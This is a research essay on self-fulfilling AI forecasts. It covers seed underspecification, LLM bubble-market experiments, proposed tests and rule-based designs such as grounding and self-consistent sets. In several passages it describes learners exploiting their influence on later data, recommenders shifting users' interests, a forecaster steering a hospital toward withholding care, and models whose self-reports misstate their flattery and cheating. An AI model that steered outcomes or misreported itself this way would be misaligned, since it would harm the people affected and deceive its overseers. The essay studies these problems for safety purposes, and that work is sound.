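Before deployment, developers would normally test a network on held-out data, meaning records they kept out of training. This test can't show whether an oracle will give every founder the pessimistic forecast, because the records cover startups whose investors never saw a forecast, and every candidate network outputs 0.4 for those. The developers would have to ask questions unlike the training data, and networks that look identical on held-out data can differ widely on such questions.

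### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs and changed only the random seed. On held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread, unlike the lower average, shows that training had not determined how the networks would handle pixelated photographs. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy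 on pixelated ones.

In another experiment, researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested whether the networks relied on gender stereotypes about professions, by comparing their choices with the share of workers in each profession who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Networks that shared an original seed tended to resemble one another, so that seed still had an effect after fine-tuning.

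On a third task, the networks' results on one unusual test mostly predicted their results on another only weakly, except when both tests targeted the same bias. If ties behave similarly, testing the oracle on founders would reveal little about how it treats banks.

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days people stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both for $\beta=0.6$ and $D=2.5$ and for $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, so both pairs fit the early data. But the standard equations predict that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show that the forecast depends on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

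Doctors can settle that question by following patients and measuring $D$, but no such measurement would settle the founder's forecast.

### Variation between runs of larger language models

More recent studies of language models find substantial but uneven agreement between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training followed much the same course in most of them, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models with different seeds disagree about the next word. The models' predictions first converged and then diverged, and only the larger models later converged again. Agreement was also less reliable on rare words than on common ones. Self-fulfilling questions must be rare in any training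 set, so runs might well disagree about them too, although the study did not test this.

Averages can hide disagreement between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines an extra training phase on artificial data. Three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but the phase's effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek. The model did so every time in all three runs, but the share of questions on which it never produced a final answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

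Developers can't avoid this problem by finding a good seed and reusing it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found no seed that was best on all of them. Averaging over seeds may be more useful. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases, such as those psychologists study in people, after fine-tuning with three seeds. Individual scores varied moderately, but their averages correlated strongly with the scores of a fully fine-tuned model. If the same holds for tie-breakers, a few low-compute runs could show which choice a training procedure tends to produce, but not what the one network that developers deploy will do.

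Asking the network how it chooses would be easier, but its answer may not be reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine tests, including flattery and cheating on tasks. The correlation averaged only 0.04. The average behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. But predicting from other models works only where models behave alike, and nobody knows whether they break ties between self-fulfilling forecasts in the same way.

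### What Krueger's tests show about the learning procedure

Developers might do better to study how the network learns. Krueger and colleagues designed their two unit tests (the random numbers and the prisoner's dilemma) to check whether a learning procedure exploits its own influence on later data. Learners often did so under population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best performers. To find out why, the researchers replaced this outer loop with one that rewarded the total score over several steps. The learners again gave up immediate reward for later reward, but only when the outer loop counted more than one step, so a longer horizon was enough to change the behaviour. The researchers could also suppress it by moving each learner to a new copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit. This brought failures close to the original level in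 most settings, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The result also held in a simulated news service, where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed their users' interests more. Moving recommenders between copies did not help in this simulation. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop changed users' interests more only when accuracy was above 60%, so a test on a less accurate version could have missed the problem.

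Even a known procedure may not determine the result. In a larger set of 30 Q-learning runs, the researchers gave the program one artificial memory and a particular starting state. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 runs and defecting in the rest. Without that memory and starting state, it always learned to defect.

These results show more about the learning procedure than about ties, because the learners could gain reward through their choice. An appendix describes a version closer to a tie, in which cooperating doesn't change the current reward, so a learner that counts only that reward has no reason to prefer either action. But cooperating still raises the next reward, which an outer loop can detect. If an outer loop selected only for accuracy on the founder's question, 0.1 and 0.9 would score equally.

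The tests are also hard to apply to a finished language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the researchers who developed them, explains that the tests evaluate learning algorithms, not models. A tester could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on the game would be more informative, although a capable model might recognise the test, especially if it had been trained on the original paper. A model might also cooperate only because it was imitating people in its training data. The post suggests using material far from that data, such as an invented language, to make simple imitation less likely.

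### Language models that forecast their own market

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a language model a probability question with a known reaction function and several self-consistent answers. The closest is a simulated market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six copies of a model forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and the forecasts set the price:

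$$p_t=\frac{\text{average forecast of }p_{t+1}+3}{1.05}.$$

The asset pays an average dividend of 3, and the interest rate is 5%. If everyone always forecasts 60, the price is always 60. But forecasts that the price's excess over 60 will grow by 5% a period also fulfil themselves. For example, if everyone expects 102 next period, the price today is 100. Infinitely many price paths grow this way, at least until the price nears 1,000, the highest forecast the experiment allowed.

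Of the 15 models, four produced a price bubble in every run and ten never did. Only Qwen3-32B varied, with bubbles in 40% of its runs. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. Each model's runs used the same trained weights and differed only in the random sampling of answers, so for most models, a few trials would have shown whether they produce bubbles in this market. But two of the models produced bubbles in six out of six runs, a result still compatible with a true rate of about 61%.

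In most of the bubbles, however, the models were extrapolating a trend, which made prices rise faster than a self-consistent path allows, so these bubbles were not ties. OpenAI's o3 may be an exception, since only 17% of its bubbles provably grew too fast. Nobody retrained the models with new seeds, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the seed from the effects of the data or the architecture.

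Testing a model by itself was also a poor guide to how it behaved alongside other models. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced them when tested alone. Gemini-3-Flash stopped forecasting 60 when the other five forecasters were copies of a trend-following model.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with a similar market, in which the reaction function had a slope of 20/21 and the only self-consistent price was 60. GPT-4 settled slightly above 60 when it had enough memory of its earlier answers. The error is hard to notice at this slope because an average forecast of 63 produces a price of about 62.9. GPT-3.5 kept fluctuating. A model may therefore miss the only self-consistent forecast, and a test of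 ties has to allow for this.

Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, prompted GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with the theory that market forecasts reinforce themselves. The effect on accuracy differed between models. But Park scored the models on the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis, past events that their forecasts could not affect.

### An experiment that would separate the views

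Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning 50 copies of a language model, each with a different seed, on forecasting questions whose outcomes the copies never influenced. The data should include other people's public forecasts and what happened next, so that the copies can learn how audiences respond. Hudson notes that a model trained only on historical data might still account for its influence once it knows it has some. The researchers would first confirm that all the copies do equally well on held-out data, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments.

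They would then describe a reaction function, tell each copy that its answer will be announced, and ask for one number. They should not feed the answer back for correction, because that would add their own tie-breaker. Some questions should have only one self-consistent answer, to serve as controls. Suppose an event has probability $0.2+0.6p$ after an announcement of $p$ and 0.3 without one. A copy that answers 0.5 is taking its influence into account, while one that answers 0.3 is ignoring it and so is not choosing among self-consistent answers.

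The founder's own curve would make a poor test, because any forecast between 0.76 and 0.93 is within a percentage point of the truth. A steeper curve separates the answers better:

$$g(p)=\begin{cases}0.2 & p\le 0.55,\\ 0.2+6(p-0.55) & 0.55<p<0.65,\\ 0.8 & p\ge 0.65.\end{cases}$$

Its self-consistent forecasts are 0.2, 0.62 and 0.8. Moving the steep part down by 0.2 changes the middle one to 0.38 and leaves the others alone. A network that starts at 0.5 and corrects its forecast would announce 0.2 on the first curve and 0.8 on the second. One that always takes the lowest number would announce 0.2 on both, and one that is biased toward the event happening would announce 0.8 on both. Asking how likely the event is *not* to happen, which is one of the tests for a preference, would then show whether a network's choice depends on the number or the outcome.

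| View | Across seeds | Across architectures | When the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of start and search | Varies if the start varies | Varies if the start or search changes | Same outcome if the search starts at 0.5; may change otherwise |
| Leaning toward a simple rule | Mostly the same | Varies with the kind of simplicity bias | Outcome changes if the rule concerns the number |
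| Leaning toward confident forecasts | Mostly the same | Mostly the same if the scoring rule is the cause | Same outcome, as long as it remains the more certain one |
| Hidden preference | The same if training caused it; may vary otherwise | The same if training caused it; may vary otherwise | Same outcome, even if the other becomes more certain |

If different seeds lead to the same forecast, the researchers could move the steep part of the curve to test whether this happens only because every copy starts its search from the same place. To distinguish a bias toward confident forecasts from a bias toward the event, they could use one curve with stable points at 0.3 and 0.9 and another with stable points at 0.1 and 0.7. Either bias would lead to 0.9 on the first curve, but on the second, a bias toward confident forecasts would lead to 0.1 and a bias toward the event would lead to 0.7.

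The researchers should report each copy's answers separately. Suppose every copy faces 40 ties. If each copy breaks each tie at random, it will choose the lower number about 20 times, give or take three. If half the copies always choose the lower number and the other half always choose the higher, the average is also 20, but each copy chooses the lower number either 0 or 40 times.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed would be too narrow a test, because the original seed's effects lasted so long in BERT. *PolyPythias* released checkpoints from all its new runs, so researchers could start with those instead of training their own models, if models that small can manage the task. To vary the architecture as well, they could follow D'Amour and colleagues, who trained each of three network designs with five seeds to forecast kidney injury.

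A serious drawback of a written formula is that it turns the forecast into a mathematics exercise, which a network might handle differently from a question about a real company. Records of past announcements and their outcomes would be more realistic, but the researchers would then have to check that the network had worked out the curve correctly.

### What a test cannot reach

Developers can run a finished network on the founder's question before publishing its forecast, but the correct forecast is different if it won't be published. If the oracle can detect that it won't be, its output should be 0.4, and the developers learn nothing about which self-fulfilling forecast it would choose. They have to make it treat the forecast as one that will be published. Hudson and Treutlein saw a related problem with oracles that are supposed to ignore the effects of one forecast on later ones. They thought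 no existing method could evaluate whether an oracle has this property.

Outcomes after deployment provide only part of the missing evidence, because we observe outcomes only for the forecasts that the oracle announces. If an oracle tells every founder 0.1, its record provides evidence only about $g(0.1)$, so we cannot tell from that record even that there was a tie.

In the laboratory the researchers choose $g$, so they know the alternatives. In the real world developers would have to estimate $g$ by announcing something near 0.9 to some founders. A hundred such announcements would measure the chance of success to within about six percentage points, but if the developers had guessed wrong about the investors, a hundred founders would have received a false forecast. Investors who learned of the trial might also trust later forecasts less, which would change the curve the trial was meant to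 measure. With a bank run there may be no second trial, because the first forecast could close the bank.

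## Whether a rule fixed in advance removes the bias

Developers who can't find out how a network will choose among self-consistent forecasts could write a rule before deployment that determines the answer, and use the network only for the estimates the rule needs. The rule could replace the announced forecast with a fixed stand-in, choose among the self-consistent forecasts by published criteria, or report a set of probabilities instead of one number.

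### Grounding the forecast

Hudson and Treutlein suggest an oracle that predicts a slightly different world, in which a simpler predictor's output, or a fixed prior over possible outputs, replaces every reference to the oracle's own forecast. Investors in that world react to the substitute, so the oracle's answer no longer depends on itself. If the substitute is always $r$, the answer is the single number $g(r)$, and the oracle has no fixed point to search for.

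For the founder, a stand-in that announces 0.4 gives an answer of 0.308, and one that announces 0.7 gives 0.674. A prior that treats every number from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives the average height of the curve,

$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,dp \approx 0.462.$$

None of these answers stays correct once real investors hear it. Announcing 0.462, for instance, lowers the founder's chance to about 0.373. Hudson and Treutlein accept this inaccuracy and say such an oracle makes imperfect predictions about the real world.

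Developers could reduce the error by adding layers, each another round of correction. With many layers, the answer depends almost entirely on which side of 0.8 the stand-in falls, so stand-ins of 0.4 and 0.7 both lead to 0.1 and a stand-in of 0.81 leads to 0.9. Whoever picks the stand-in therefore determines the founder's chances. Hudson and Treutlein leave open which prior or simpler oracle to use. They warn that letting the oracle control the choice would be risky, but think naming a particular model in advance could be quite easy.

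The stand-in can also be silence. In an older proposal by Stuart Armstrong, developers hide a small random share of the forecasts until the questions are settled, and train the network only on those. The network learns to forecast as though nobody will see its answer, so it gives the founder a forecast of 0.4. Hudson and Treutlein point out that operators who want an answer will probably ask the question again in other words. A published forecast then affects the outcome used to score the hidden one, and training again favours fixed points. Heitzig's simpler objection is that the assumption of silence becomes false as soon as the founder reads the answer.

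### Choosing by written criteria

In the Scientist AI design, the separate program that selects the forecast has to use explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues would accept criteria such as the training objective, calibration on past data, fixed test suites, how closely a candidate forecast satisfies self-consistency, and the network's own estimates of harm.

Most of these rules don't separate 0.1 from 0.9. Both forecasts come from the same network, so its training loss and its calibration on past data are the same for both, and both are exactly self-consistent. Rounding can then break the tie by accident. A program that stores probabilities in eight bits can only announce multiples of 1/256, and none of these equals 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The multiple with the smallest self-consistency error is 205/256, or about 0.801, with an error of 0.00013. The multiples nearest 0.9 and 0.1 have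 errors of 0.00032 and 0.00079. A program that minimised this error would therefore announce 205/256, the forecast next to the unstable 0.8, which isn't obvious from the criterion.

The program can use predicted harm to choose between the candidate forecasts, but someone has to define harm. If harm means the company failing, the program announces 0.9. Suppose instead that harm means investors losing more than a million dollars, and that they would risk that much only after an encouraging forecast. The chance of harm is then about 10% if the program announces 0.9 and zero if it announces 0.1, so it announces 0.1. The network's estimates are the same under both definitions. If harm means an AI system escaping human oversight, which is one of the paper's examples, neither forecast is likely to affect it, so the program needs another criterion.

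The same definition of harm also determines whether the system answers at all. With no forecast, the odds that the company fails are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Announcing a 0.1 chance of survival raises them to 9, an increase of about 1.8 in the log-odds. If harm means failure, a guardrail that blocks increases above 1 in the log-odds of harm would withhold that forecast but release a forecast of 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people, and call it an important and very difficult normative question. Hudson and Treutlein write that an oracle would ideally give whichever prediction is better for humanity, but people hoped that building oracles would let them avoid specifying what is better. Written criteria don't solve this problem, but they let the founder or a regulator see and dispute how the program chose.

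Another option is for the oracle to forecast the outcome of each available action and for a person to pick one. Hudson shows that a single forecaster scored on accuracy can still influence this choice. In his intensive-care example, the forecaster scores best by reporting a 90% risk of death without extra care and a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds care that would have cut the risk to 20%, and the 90% forecast is accurate. His remedy is to use two or more forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster that steers the hospital toward a more predictable outcome then helps the others as much as itself. This works when one person makes the decision. The founder's investors decide separately, so she could not tell from forecasts for "if they stay" and "if they leave" which will happen.

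### Reporting a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, so he extends the reaction function $g$ from numbers to sets. Let $f(C)$ be the founder's chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. Announcing a set with one member is the same as announcing that number, so $f(\{p\})=g(p)$. Announcing the empty set amounts to declining to answer, so $f(\emptyset)$ is the baseline of 0.4.

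Requiring the resulting probability to belong to the announced set, so that $f(C)\in C$, is too weak to determine which set to announce. The sets $\{0.1\}$ and $\{0.9\}$ both meet this requirement, and no smaller set inside either one does, so someone would still have to choose between them. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 also meets it, whatever the question.

Heitzig's stronger requirement takes into account that readers may narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" is entitled to settle on 0.2 and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains every probability that some such narrowing would bring about, and nothing else:

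$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\}.$$

The right-hand side is a function of $C$, written $F(C)$. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging $C$ can add members to $F(C)$ but never remove any. Tarski's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for rising reaction functions, also applies to an operation on sets that has this property. In this form, usually called the Knaster–Tarski theorem, it guarantees a least fixed point, which here is a strongly self-consistent set contained in every other such set. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report that set. $F$ has the required property by construction, so the theorem applies however investors react.

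The oracle can find the least set by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ repeatedly. For that it needs to know how investors react to sets with several members. Heitzig assumes that they respond to the midpoint $m$ of the announced range, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result toward the baseline. If $w$ is the width of the range,

$$f(C)=(1-0.6w)\,g(m)+0.6w\times 0.4.$$

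The empty set has only itself as a subset, so the first round gives $\{0.4\}$. That set has two subsets, the empty set and itself, and the second round gives $\{0.4,\ 0.308\}$. The third round covers four subsets. Announcing 0.308 alone leads to 0.227, and announcing it together with 0.4 leads to 0.273, so the set becomes $\{0.4,\ 0.308,\ 0.273,\ 0.227\}$.

Later rounds add values that approach 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore works with closed sets, which include the limits of their members. On a fine grid, the least set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered single values up to 0.40.

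The least set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Any set of numbers between 0.1 and 0.4 has a midpoint in that range, and $g$ at that midpoint is between 0.1 and 0.308. The pull toward 0.4 cannot take the result above 0.4, so the iteration never leaves the range. The least set therefore stays in the lower basin, where the baseline is.

Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. This set runs from 0.10 to 0.90 for the founder. He calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", since with one the forecaster says as little as possible and with the other the forecaster treats all the equilibria alike. People can at least make that decision once, for all questions, before they know which outcomes it will favour.

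Scattered values are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves that the least interval has a simple form under three conditions: $g$ is continuous, $g$ never falls, and announcing a set never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual members. If $a$ is the baseline and $p^*$ is the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from $a$, the least interval is

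$$[\min(a,p^*),\ \max(a,p^*)].$$

For the founder, this gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Her investors' reactions violate the third condition, because announcing the range from 0.98 to 1 gives her a chance of about 0.941, while announcing any single number in that range gives at least 0.945. The answer is still right, because any self-consistent interval has to contain 0.4 and all the corrections that lead from it to 0.1, and the reactions to sets inside the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 stay inside it.

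A slight change in the baseline can make the least interval jump. Under the theorem's conditions, a baseline of 0.79 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives the interval from 0.81 to 0.9.

A set also leaves part of the choice to the people who read it. If the oracle announces 0.1 to 0.9, Heitzig's formula gives the founder a chance of about 0.41. But if cautious investors act on the lowest number they hear, her chance is 0.1, and if investors act on the highest, it is 0.9. Her chance therefore depends on the investors' attitude to uncertainty. The range is strongly self-consistent in all three cases, so the same published answer is correct whether she will probably fail or probably succeed. This is consistent with what Heitzig wants, since he objects to the oracle choosing but not to its answer having an influence.

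### The reaction function has to come from somewhere

These calculations assume that $g$ is known. In practice a network would estimate it, and the network's inductive bias can affect the estimate. In Heitzig's design, one network predicts what would follow each hypothetical report, and a separate search computes the set. The network is trained only for accuracy, with no learning signal from the search's result. But only the report the oracle actually makes has an observed outcome, and Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate the reaction to the others.

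The designs depend on this estimate to different degrees. Grounding with one layer requires only the reaction to the stand-in, which developers can observe if the stand-in is a real forecaster already in use. A program that chooses among self-consistent forecasts requires $g$ across the whole range, because it must find those forecasts first. Heitzig's sets also require the reaction to every subset of the answer.

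In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang studied when past records can supply such an estimate. They prove that if each forecast is a fixed function of what the forecaster knew about the case, the forecast's effect cannot in general be determined from the records. Suppose an oracle gives each company a quality score between 0 and 1 and announces that score as its forecast. Companies with a score of 0.3 succeed 30% of the time, those with 0.6 succeed 60% of the time, and so on. If the oracle now announced 0.9 for a company with a score of 0.3, the company's chance of success would be 0.3 if quality explains the whole pattern, 0.9 if the forecasts explain it, and 0.6 if each contributes half. In the first and third cases, the company's only self-consistent forecast is 0.3, while in the second every forecast is self-consistent. All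 three explanations fit the records equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines whether it finds one self-consistent forecast or many. A bias toward using fewer inputs, for example, might lead it to ignore the forecasts.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions that can solve the problem. Adding random noise to the forecasts works best, although a bank, for example, may not be allowed to set interest rates at random. Forecasts that take only a few distinct values also help, because similar companies on either side of a cutoff then receive different forecasts. The third condition is that the forecaster's formula is more complicated than the true relationship. This condition relies on inductive bias, because it assumes that the real effects are simple. In experiments on partly simulated census data, each condition let ordinary training learn effects that carried over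 to a new forecaster. When none of them held, giving the network the old forecasts as an extra input made its predictions worse.

A network can also get $g$ wrong by extending it from familiar forecasts to unfamiliar ones. Suppose an oracle has always announced numbers close to 0.1, with enough noise to reveal that the slope there is 0.49. If the network extends the curve as a straight line, it estimates that announcing 0.9 would give the founder a chance of about 0.495. The only self-consistent forecast it finds is 0.1, and the least interval is 0.1 to 0.4. Now suppose the oracle has always announced numbers close to 0.9, where the slope is 0.79. With a straight line from there, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.9, and the least interval becomes 0.4 to 0.9. The investors, the baseline and the rule are the same in both cases, but the rule leads to opposite advice because the earlier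 announcements were different.

Neural networks may have their own default forecast for unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that networks' outputs often move toward a constant as their inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For log loss, that answer is the average rate in the data. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with some exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants.

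They did not study forecasts that affect outcomes, and a familiar company with an unusual forecast may not be unfamiliar enough to cause the effect. If it did, moving the founder's whole curve only 1.1% of the way toward an average of 0.4 would remove the self-consistent forecasts at 0.8 and 0.9. The pessimistic one would move upward but remain unless the curve became completely flat.

### How small an error matters

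The founder's curve is so sensitive because it stays close to the diagonal. If the estimate of $g$ is off by a small constant amount $e$, a self-consistent forecast at $p$ moves by about

$$\frac{e}{1-g'(p)}.$$

At 0.1 this is about twice the error, and at 0.9 it is nearly five times. The approximation fails when two fixed points meet and disappear. The table keeps the baseline at 0.4 and assumes that reactions to sets meet the condition in Heitzig's interval theorem.

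| Error in the estimated chance | Self-consistent forecasts | Even-handed interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 percentage points too high | 0.11, 0.77, 0.92 | 0.11 to 0.92 |
| 0.3 percentage points too low | 0.09, 0.82, 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.88 |
| 0.5 percentage points too low | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.40 |

An error of half a percentage point is enough to remove the optimistic future even from the even-handed answer. Removing the pessimistic future would take an error of more than nine points in the other direction.

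Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a fitted reaction function: a shortage of data, which more data can fix, and misspecification, which more data of the same kind do not fix because the model cannot represent the true curve. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) treats misspecification as unavoidable and picks the model that does best in the worst case over a range of reaction functions near the estimate. Developers could adapt this idea to sets by computing the even-handed interval for every curve within half a point of the estimate and reporting an interval that covers them all. If the estimate were exactly right, the founder would receive an interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.92. Someone would still have to decide how wide a range of curves to consider.

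Lin and Zrnic conclude in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) that a misspecified model of the reaction can work far better than no model, as long as it is not too badly misspecified. But they measure success by the loss on the outcomes a predictor causes. For the founder, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, so a guarantee of low loss doesn't show which of them a misspecified model would lead to.

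### Whether the bias is easier to find there

The best defence of these designs is that outcomes can contradict an estimate of $g$, although they can never contradict a choice of 0.1 over 0.9. For example, a network is wrong if it estimates a 0.495 chance of success after an announcement of 0.9. If the developers announced 0.9 to twenty founders, about eighteen would succeed, rather than the ten or so that the estimate implies.

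Developers can also make such checks part of training. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the records must include the forecasts as well as data on companies and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a forecaster gradually and staying close to forecasts whose effects are known. This caution would make it hard for an oracle that starts at 0.1 to discover the optimistic forecast. On the way to 0.9, it would have to announce numbers such as 0.4, which are inaccurate and leave the founder with a worse chance than announcing nothing.

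Small errors are much harder to catch. Confirming by two standard errors that the founder's curve rises above the diagonal at 0.85 would take more than 20,000 founders who all heard that number. Training does little to correct such errors, because underestimating her chance by half a percentage point adds only 0.000025 to the expected quadratic penalty, and adds nothing if the oracle never announces a forecast in that region. A network that leaned toward predicting her failure, for any reason, could therefore remove the optimistic answer with almost no increase in its training penalty, and the written rule would then choose from the answers that remain.

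Such a lean would at least be an error, so the argument that coordinated errors are rare could apply to it. But an error here means a departure from the Bayesian answer, and for announcements that nobody has ever made, that answer also depends heavily on the prior. A prior that favours short descriptions might favour a flat or straight curve.

How much this matters depends on the curve. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the founder's chance is never more than half a percentage point above the forecast. On the steeper test curve, with self-consistent forecasts at 0.2, 0.62 and 0.8, the gap reaches 15 percentage points, so an estimate of the curve would have to be wrong by more than that to miss the optimistic answer. Developers can measure this gap on their estimated curve before publishing anything. If the gap is smaller than the estimate's likely error, they have reason not to trust the rule's answer.
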